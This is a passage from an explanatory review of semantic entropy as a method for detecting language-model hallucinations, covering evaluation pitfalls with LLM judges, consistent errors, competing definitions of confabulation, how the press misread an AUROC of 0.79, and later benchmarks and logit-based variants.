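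Answer length is a more serious rival. When the prompts included worked examples, the average length of a model's sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. On Llama, the best length measure reached 0.751 and semantic entropy 0.773. Both comparisons used the LLM judge. An advantage of about 0.02 is small for a method that needs a second model to compare the answers.

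Scores from a single judge are also noisy. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04 with one judge, and that using four judges roughly halved it. They therefore averaged their results over several judge models and prompts. On question answering, the version of semantic entropy in the *Nature* paper was among the top three methods in 56% of their tests, more often than any of the 13 other measures. P(True) was in the top three in 25% of tests, and naive entropy in none.

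Ielanskyi and colleagues also looked at how much someone could improve a method's standing by picking the most favourable marking scheme. Semantic entropy rose only from 56% to 67%, while a method based on the least likely token in the answer rose from 12.5% to 50%. They recommend adding tasks that need no judge, such as programming problems, where answers can be checked with software tests. No method did best on every kind of task.

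### How far the warning holds

The circularity objection to the *Nature* paper is weak, because GPT-4 compared answers with references from outside the experiment and the hand-marked biographies support the main result. The concern about bias is better founded, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did similar work and an overall agreement rate can't show whether they made the same mistakes. But semantic entropy still outperformed the rival methods when other researchers used other judges, so GPT-4's marks probably don't explain its lead. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact figure of 0.790.

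Researchers could settle the remaining doubt with fairly little work. They could take the questions on which all ten answers agreed, mark the main answers by hand, and count the wrong ones that GPT-4 had accepted. Marking the main answers to high-entropy questions by hand would show how often GPT-4 had rejected a correct answer that the grouping step had also treated as different.

Verspoor's warning applies much more strongly when an LLM judges without reference answers, which is common where no agreed answer exists. The judge then relies on its own knowledge to decide what is correct, so the studies of shared errors apply directly. Adding more frontier judges would not help much if they fail on the same cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share.

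## What the method misses and how it was received

Semantic entropy can't detect a consistent error, because ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong. In their *Nature* paper, the OATML researchers acknowledge that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's press release that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that AI's most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic".

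The 2024 test counted consistent errors as wrong answers, which lowered the AUROC to 0.790. The researchers therefore call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is fair, but users want to know about all kinds of wrong answers.

### How many errors stay the same

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers meant the same thing. Their figures imply that 14% of these unanimous answers were wrong for ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA, and 44% for Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese factual questions.

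In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested four models on seven sets of tasks, including handwritten cheques and financial summaries. Among the questions the models got wrong, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% to 99%. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, close to chance.

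These results probably make the method look worse than it is. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouped answers with similar embeddings instead of using bidirectional entailment. Two cheque amounts that differ in one digit can have very similar embeddings. When the researchers computed a different entropy directly from the similarities, without grouping the answers, GPT-5.4's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques and from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries. The grouping had therefore hidden variation in some of its wrong answers.

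Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found confident errors on questions that models could answer, which suggests that learning something false is not the only cause of consistent errors. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly on all six tries, then put a harmless-looking introduction before them. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, prepare for a test, and the text contains a few deliberate mistakes.

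Some of the answers now came out wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these were above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. These confident errors appeared with all three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. They also tended to recur on the same questions under both introductions. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17% for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, compared with 3% for errors picked at random.

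The 10–40% figure is a share of one kind of error, in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, with introductions that the researchers knew would provoke mistakes. It is weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary use. But the models had answered the same questions correctly without the introductions, which shows that repeating a prompt can miss an error that rewording it would expose.

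### The 2026 redefinition of confabulation

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a classification based on this difference between repeating and rewording. It uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense from the 2024 paper, even though Yarin Gal was the senior author of that paper.

Hazel Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer that expresses no doubt. They then reword the question, or change the instructions or the sampling settings, without adding any information. If at least one version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because the model evidently has the knowledge. If no version produces the right answer and none of the answers expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, a medical term for the false accounts that some people with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory.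 If no version produces the right answer but some answers express doubt, they call this expressed uncertainty and don't count it as a hallucination.

| What the model does | 2024 term | 2026 term |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes gives the right answer, sometimes a wrong one | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Gives various wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Repeats one wrong answer, however the question is worded | Consistent error | Confabulation |
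| Repeats one wrong answer to this wording, but is right with another | Consistent error | Semantic illusion |

The sotorasib error was the original example of a confabulation, but it now counts as a semantic illusion because the model sometimes answers G12C. The two definitions agree only in the second row.

Kim and colleagues used the new categories to test 14 methods of detecting or correcting errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the models' errors were confabulations in the new sense. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, and in most of the other cases the models expressed uncertainty instead. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining confabulations.

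That miss rate is high, but it applies to a small group of errors and varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. It does not cover semantic entropy, which is not among the 14 methods in the paper's table. The most similar method listed is SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model's other sampled answers support its main one. Semantic entropy could not catch the errors in the third row of the table above, but it could catch those in the second.

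Both senses of "confabulation" are now in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes another variant of the method, keeps the 2024 meaning. To interpret a claim that detectors miss half of all confabulations, a reader needs to know which definition it uses.

### First reactions

News coverage in June 2024 was mostly favorable, but noted that the method misses errors a model makes consistently and needs a lot of computing power. TIME reported that it takes about ten times as much as a normal chatbot conversation, and Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* put the figure at five to ten times. Most of this computation comes from generating ten answers instead of one. Grouping the answers adds more, because if all ten differ, the method has to compare 45 pairs in both directions.

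Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher formerly at Oxford, told Scientific American that it was worth paying a little extra to avoid as many hallucinations as possible. Gal called this a small price where reliability matters. Farquhar told Axios that the cost would be a problem for some applications and "totally worth it" for others, which seems right, since a hospital can more easily wait for ten answers to a question about a drug than a free chatbot can produce ten answers to every question.

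Farquhar suggested to TIME that OpenAI could add a button to ChatGPT that shows a certainty score for an answer, or that developers could build the method into tools for high-stakes work. He said of the lawyer fined over cases ChatGPT had invented, "This would have saved him." That is plausible because a model that invents a case will often invent a different one the next time.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told TIME it was "nice research" but warned against getting too excited. He thought it was very unclear how far a deployed chatbot could incorporate it. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research told Axios that developers still have to work out which kind of uncertainty to show people, and how. In a study by Vaughan and colleagues, people who saw a medical answer beginning with words like "I'm not sure, but..." trusted it less and agreed with it less often. A more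 general phrase, such as "There is uncertainty but...", had a similar but not statistically significant effect. The value of Farquhar's button would therefore depend partly on its wording.

Some medical authors were more confident. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". In the radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues, however, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were still wrong after the filter removed the uncertain questions.

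The press release on Scimex quoted Verspoor's warning about circularity. TIME and Axios did not mention the warning, and Scientific American quoted her only on other points. A search for the commentary's title found no published reply to it.

### What 79% means

TIME reported that the method can tell correct answers from incorrect ones "approximately 79% of the time", and Axios reported that it can determine whether an answer is a confabulation about 79% of the time. Both misread the AUROC of 0.790, which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A user has only one answer to judge, so someone has to choose the score above which the system flags it.

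Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Here are two invented detectors that do nothing but flag an answer or let it pass. Both have an AUROC of exactly 0.79:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 68 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 of 900 | 288 of 900 |
| Answers classified correctly | 88% | 70% |
| Flagged answers that are really wrong | 43% | 24% |

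Neither detector has an accuracy of 79%. More than half of each detector's alarms are false because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. A system that never raised an alarm would classify 90% of the answers correctly but miss every wrong one.

### Errors in current models

Narayanan also told TIME that hallucination rates had been declining as models improved, but that people would keep trying to use the models for harder tasks, where failure is more likely. Even the best models still fail to answer some difficult questions correctly. In a listing by Artificial Analysis from about September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, at 67%.

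The firm's guessing rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model that knows more can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers overall. The rates also don't separate guesses that would change on a second try from those that wouldn't, so they can't be used to work out how many guesses semantic entropy would catch.

### A baseline for later work

By 2026, semantic entropy had become a standard method for researchers to compare their own detectors with. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, included it among 16 detectors that they tested on 17 datasets. These are the average AUROCs on question answering for four of the detectors:

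| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy came last of the four on every model, even behind perplexity, which needs only one answer. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten, but that probably explains little of the drop, since Chejarla's average fell by only about 0.02 with the same change. The choice of questions may matter more, because Li's average includes multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly varies, and questions with a supporting passage, which the Oxford group had left out.

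SAPLMA is a classifier that learns from the model's internal activity on questions whose answers have already been marked right or wrong. In 2024, a similar classifier did worse than semantic entropy, especially when its training questions came from a different dataset. Li and colleagues trained and tested SAPLMA on parts of the same dataset, so their test would not have exposed this weakness. Their result is a good argument for using SAPLMA when a developer has marked examples of the questions users will ask, but a weaker one otherwise.

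*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a smaller benchmark, tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions in each of three subject areas. Overall, semantic entropy was lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, the opposite of what the method relies on. The models settled on common misconceptions when they were wrong, but framed correct answers in different ways. One of the three question sets was TruthfulQA, which is made up of questions that people often get wrong because of such misconceptions. The 2024 definition excludes errors of this kind.

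Cherif reversed the scores before reporting them, which hides an exception. The reversed AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of the four models, was 0.307 on the TruthfulQA questions. Without the reversal it is 0.693, so the method worked as intended for that model. Both results are uncertain because the test used so few questions.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation the method needs. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, got the same AUROC with 41% fewer answers on average, or about six instead of ten. Their software keeps a running estimate of the entropy and its uncertainty. It stops generating answers once the uncertainty is small enough, so easy questions need fewer answers than hard ones.

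Ciosek and colleagues' method needs fewer answers largely because it uses their probabilities more fully. If the model gives its first answer a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so the entropy is probably low and there is little reason to ask again. They therefore found their estimate useful even with a single answer. But the method still estimates semantic entropy, and even a perfect estimate would be near zero when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

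### Repairing the zero

Ma and colleagues proposed Semantic Energy, a method that tries to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when all the answers agree. Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a raw score, called a logit. The conversion to probabilities keeps only the differences between logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 12 and 2 for one question, and 5 and −5 for another. The first token gets a probability of about 0.99995 both times, although its logit was much higher for the first question.

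Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information matters, because high logits suggest that the model saw plenty of relevant text in training. Their method samples answers and groups them by meaning, as before, but then scores a group C by its logits:

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in the answer)

where n is the number of answers sampled and the sum runs over the answers in the group. A higher value means more uncertainty. If every answer to the first question consisted of tokens with a logit of 12, the score would be −12. For the second question, with logits of 5, it would be −5. Semantic entropy would be zero for both, but the new score marks the second answer as less certain.

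On questions where all the answers agreed, the AUROC rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to between 0.59 and 0.67. Over all questions, it rose by between 0.03 and 0.06. The method therefore improves detection, but is a weak detector by itself. The theory behind it is also loose. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training objective, so nothing in that objective fixes how high the logits should be. Ma and colleagues concede that logits behave like a measure of confidence only because of side effects of how developers set up and train models. The method also needs access to the logits, which companies often don't provide.

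Pawar and colleagues used the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, which a company's interface may provide. One of their methods uses semantic entropy when the answers form two or more groups, and a classifier based on token probabilities when they form only one. Another, called Stacked, gives both kinds of information to a single classifier for every question. Stacked was the best or joint best type of method in 11 of 26 comparisons, and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. Both methods need training examples already marked as right or wrong.

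Token probabilities also fail to flag some wrong answers. Among wrong answers that formed a single group, 21% to 56%, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer.
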